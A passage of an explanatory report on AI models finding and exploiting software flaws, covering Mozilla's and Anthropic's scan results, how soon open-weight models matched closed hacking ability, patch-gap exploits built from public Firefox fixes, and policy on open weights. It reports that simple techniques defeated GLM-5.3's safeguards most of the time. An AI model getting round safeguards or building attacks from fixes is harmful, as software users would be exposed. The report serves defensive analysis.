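Firefox is the clearest case of actual repair. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with roughly 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the increase both to more capable models and to Mozilla's better methods of directing them and filtering the results.

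Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. Its figures for serious flaws on 22 May show how much work remained after the scan:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers, some without a prior check | 530 |
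| Repaired | 75 |

If the unchecked findings were as reliable as the checked ones, the scan had found nearly 3,900 flaws that were truly high or critical in severity. Even if Anthropic had made all 530 of its reports since the April announcement, reporting 3,900 flaws at that pace would take about 11 months, longer than the four to seven months AISI estimates for the lag.

The figure of 75 repairs is preliminary. Maintainers normally have 90 days before the finder publishes a flaw, and Anthropic may have missed some repairs made without public notice. But Anthropic also acknowledged that repairs were a bottleneck. A serious flaw took two weeks to repair on average, and some maintainers asked the company to send reports more slowly.

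Companies that fixed their own code moved faster. In three weeks, customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a model on general sale, to fix over 2,100 flaws of unstated severity. In June, Anthropic said it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them. In September, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic still measured the head start by the 10,000 flaws that partners had found, a figure that does not show how many the partners had fixed.

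### How long did the restriction last?

Anthropic put a model of the same class on general sale only nine weeks later. On 2 June, the company wrote that it had not yet developed strong enough safeguards for such a release. On 9 June, it launched Claude Fable 5 with safeguards against misuse. The US government soon ordered Anthropic to suspend access, and customers got the model back on 1 July.

For open-weight models, the answer depends on the test:

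| Model | Available from | Days after 7 April | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April | 0 | Selected organisations |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 63 | Customers, with safeguards |
| GLM-5.3 | About 28 August | About 143 | Anyone, by download |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 November | 211 | Anyone, by download |

An indirect comparison suggests that an open model had caught up with Mythos Preview in general ability by November. By Raschka's count, Kimi K3.1 Pro outscored Claude Fable 5, which is in the same class as Mythos Preview but may not have had exactly the same ability.

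GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks without human help, the most worrying of Mythos Preview's skills, but the evidence does not establish that it was as good overall. It trailed closed models by six to seven months on Epoch AI's hacking index. In tests by the security firm Irregular, it completed only 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was Irregular's best result for an open model, but it was still behind the leading closed ones.

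The evidence that Kimi K3.1 Pro caught up with a closed model is stronger. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Kimi matched Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than the earlier ones. Kimi was the first open-weight model to do so. Neither model completed the institute's hardest simulation, and by then Anthropic had a more capable model than Mythos 5.

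If Mythos 5 is at least as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, defenders had at most 211 days before an open model matched Mythos Preview. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. The first open model to match it came out five months later, slightly earlier than that range, though a release from one company doesn't by itself fulfil the forecast.

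The Chinese developers also took precautions. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested it. Moonshot announced that it had reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's offensive abilities, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), but AISI's result suggests that plenty of ability remained. Safeguards in open models are also easier to defeat. In simulated tests by Fasano and colleagues, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but failed against the protected Claude models. Anthropic, which makes Claude, competes with Z.ai, but AISI also found that safeguards hardly interfered with its tests of earlier open models.

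### When a repair reveals the flaw

A security fix can help attackers. Open-source developers often publish corrected code before users receive the update, and anyone who compares it with the old version may be able to work out what was wrong. Security researchers call the time between publication and update the patch gap. Attackers used to need considerable skill and time to exploit it.

In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview could build working attacks from published fixes. By October, an open model could do the same. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3 on the six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. For all six, the model built an attack that could read a file from a visitor's computer, using only information that was public when each version came out.

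Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the model had up to 48 hours to find it. The whole Firefox study cost more than $100,000, mostly for experiments and for building a realistic test environment, so a beginner could not have repeated it for $1,000. The attacks on the latest versions relied on a second flaw that was not yet public. The researchers reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October. Similar attempts against Google's Chrome failed, although the team spent about $100,000 on them too.

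Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week, but an attack that takes less than two days can still reach users first. Ament and colleagues advise developers to keep security fixes private until they are ready to send them to users, and to shorten the wait between test versions and final releases. As defenders in programmes like Glasswing repair more flaws, attackers have more fixes to study, so users benefit only if the repairs reach them quickly.

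### How governments use the lag

In July 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, advised against restricting open-weight models for now. It recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence of risks and prepare to act if the risks grew. This approach depends on the lag, because officials need time to study a new ability in closed models and reach a decision before it appears in open ones.

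The UK has concentrated on defenders. AISI repeated the National Cyber Security Centre's advice to put basic protections in place and use AI for defence. These measures can help even if a developer releases a dangerous model earlier than expected.

Governments can also test an open model after it appears online but before its developer releases the weights. UK AISI and CAISI published their hacking assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. The model completed the institutes' 32-step network attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models completed it in six or seven. The assessment gave defenders a few days' notice, but Moonshot still controlled the release of the weights.

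### The American dispute over open weights

Kimi K3's arrival coincided with reports on 20 July that the Trump administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models. Four days later, 25 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, published a letter against "premature restrictions on downloadable AI models", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. TechRadar reported that OpenAI signed later.

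Nvidia's copy of the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* argues that the United States should build a strong open ecosystem because open models increase competition and give Americans more control over the technology they use. The copy on Microsoft's website also defends distillation and proposes targeted legal and commercial measures against unlawful copying of closed models, rather than broad restrictions on the technique.

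Nearly 200 Silicon Valley companies made a separate appeal to keep Chinese open-weight models available, according to a Politico report cited by AskFuzz. Start-ups among them said these models were a cheap substitute for American companies' paid services.

Anthropic did not sign the July letter, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also opposed a ban, calling it protectionist and ineffective. Fortune (2026) reported that he instead wanted limits on chip exports to China, action against distillation and stronger safety tests for all models, open or closed. In public, the companies therefore disagreed more about how to slow Chinese developers and what tests to require than about whether to ban open models.

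A ban in one country would also do little to reduce the danger at issue in the preparation argument. American companies would probably obey it, but criminals and people abroad could still download the weights. Testing before release could give defenders more warning, but only if developers in other countries took part.

The dispute did not stop Moonshot from publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro in November.
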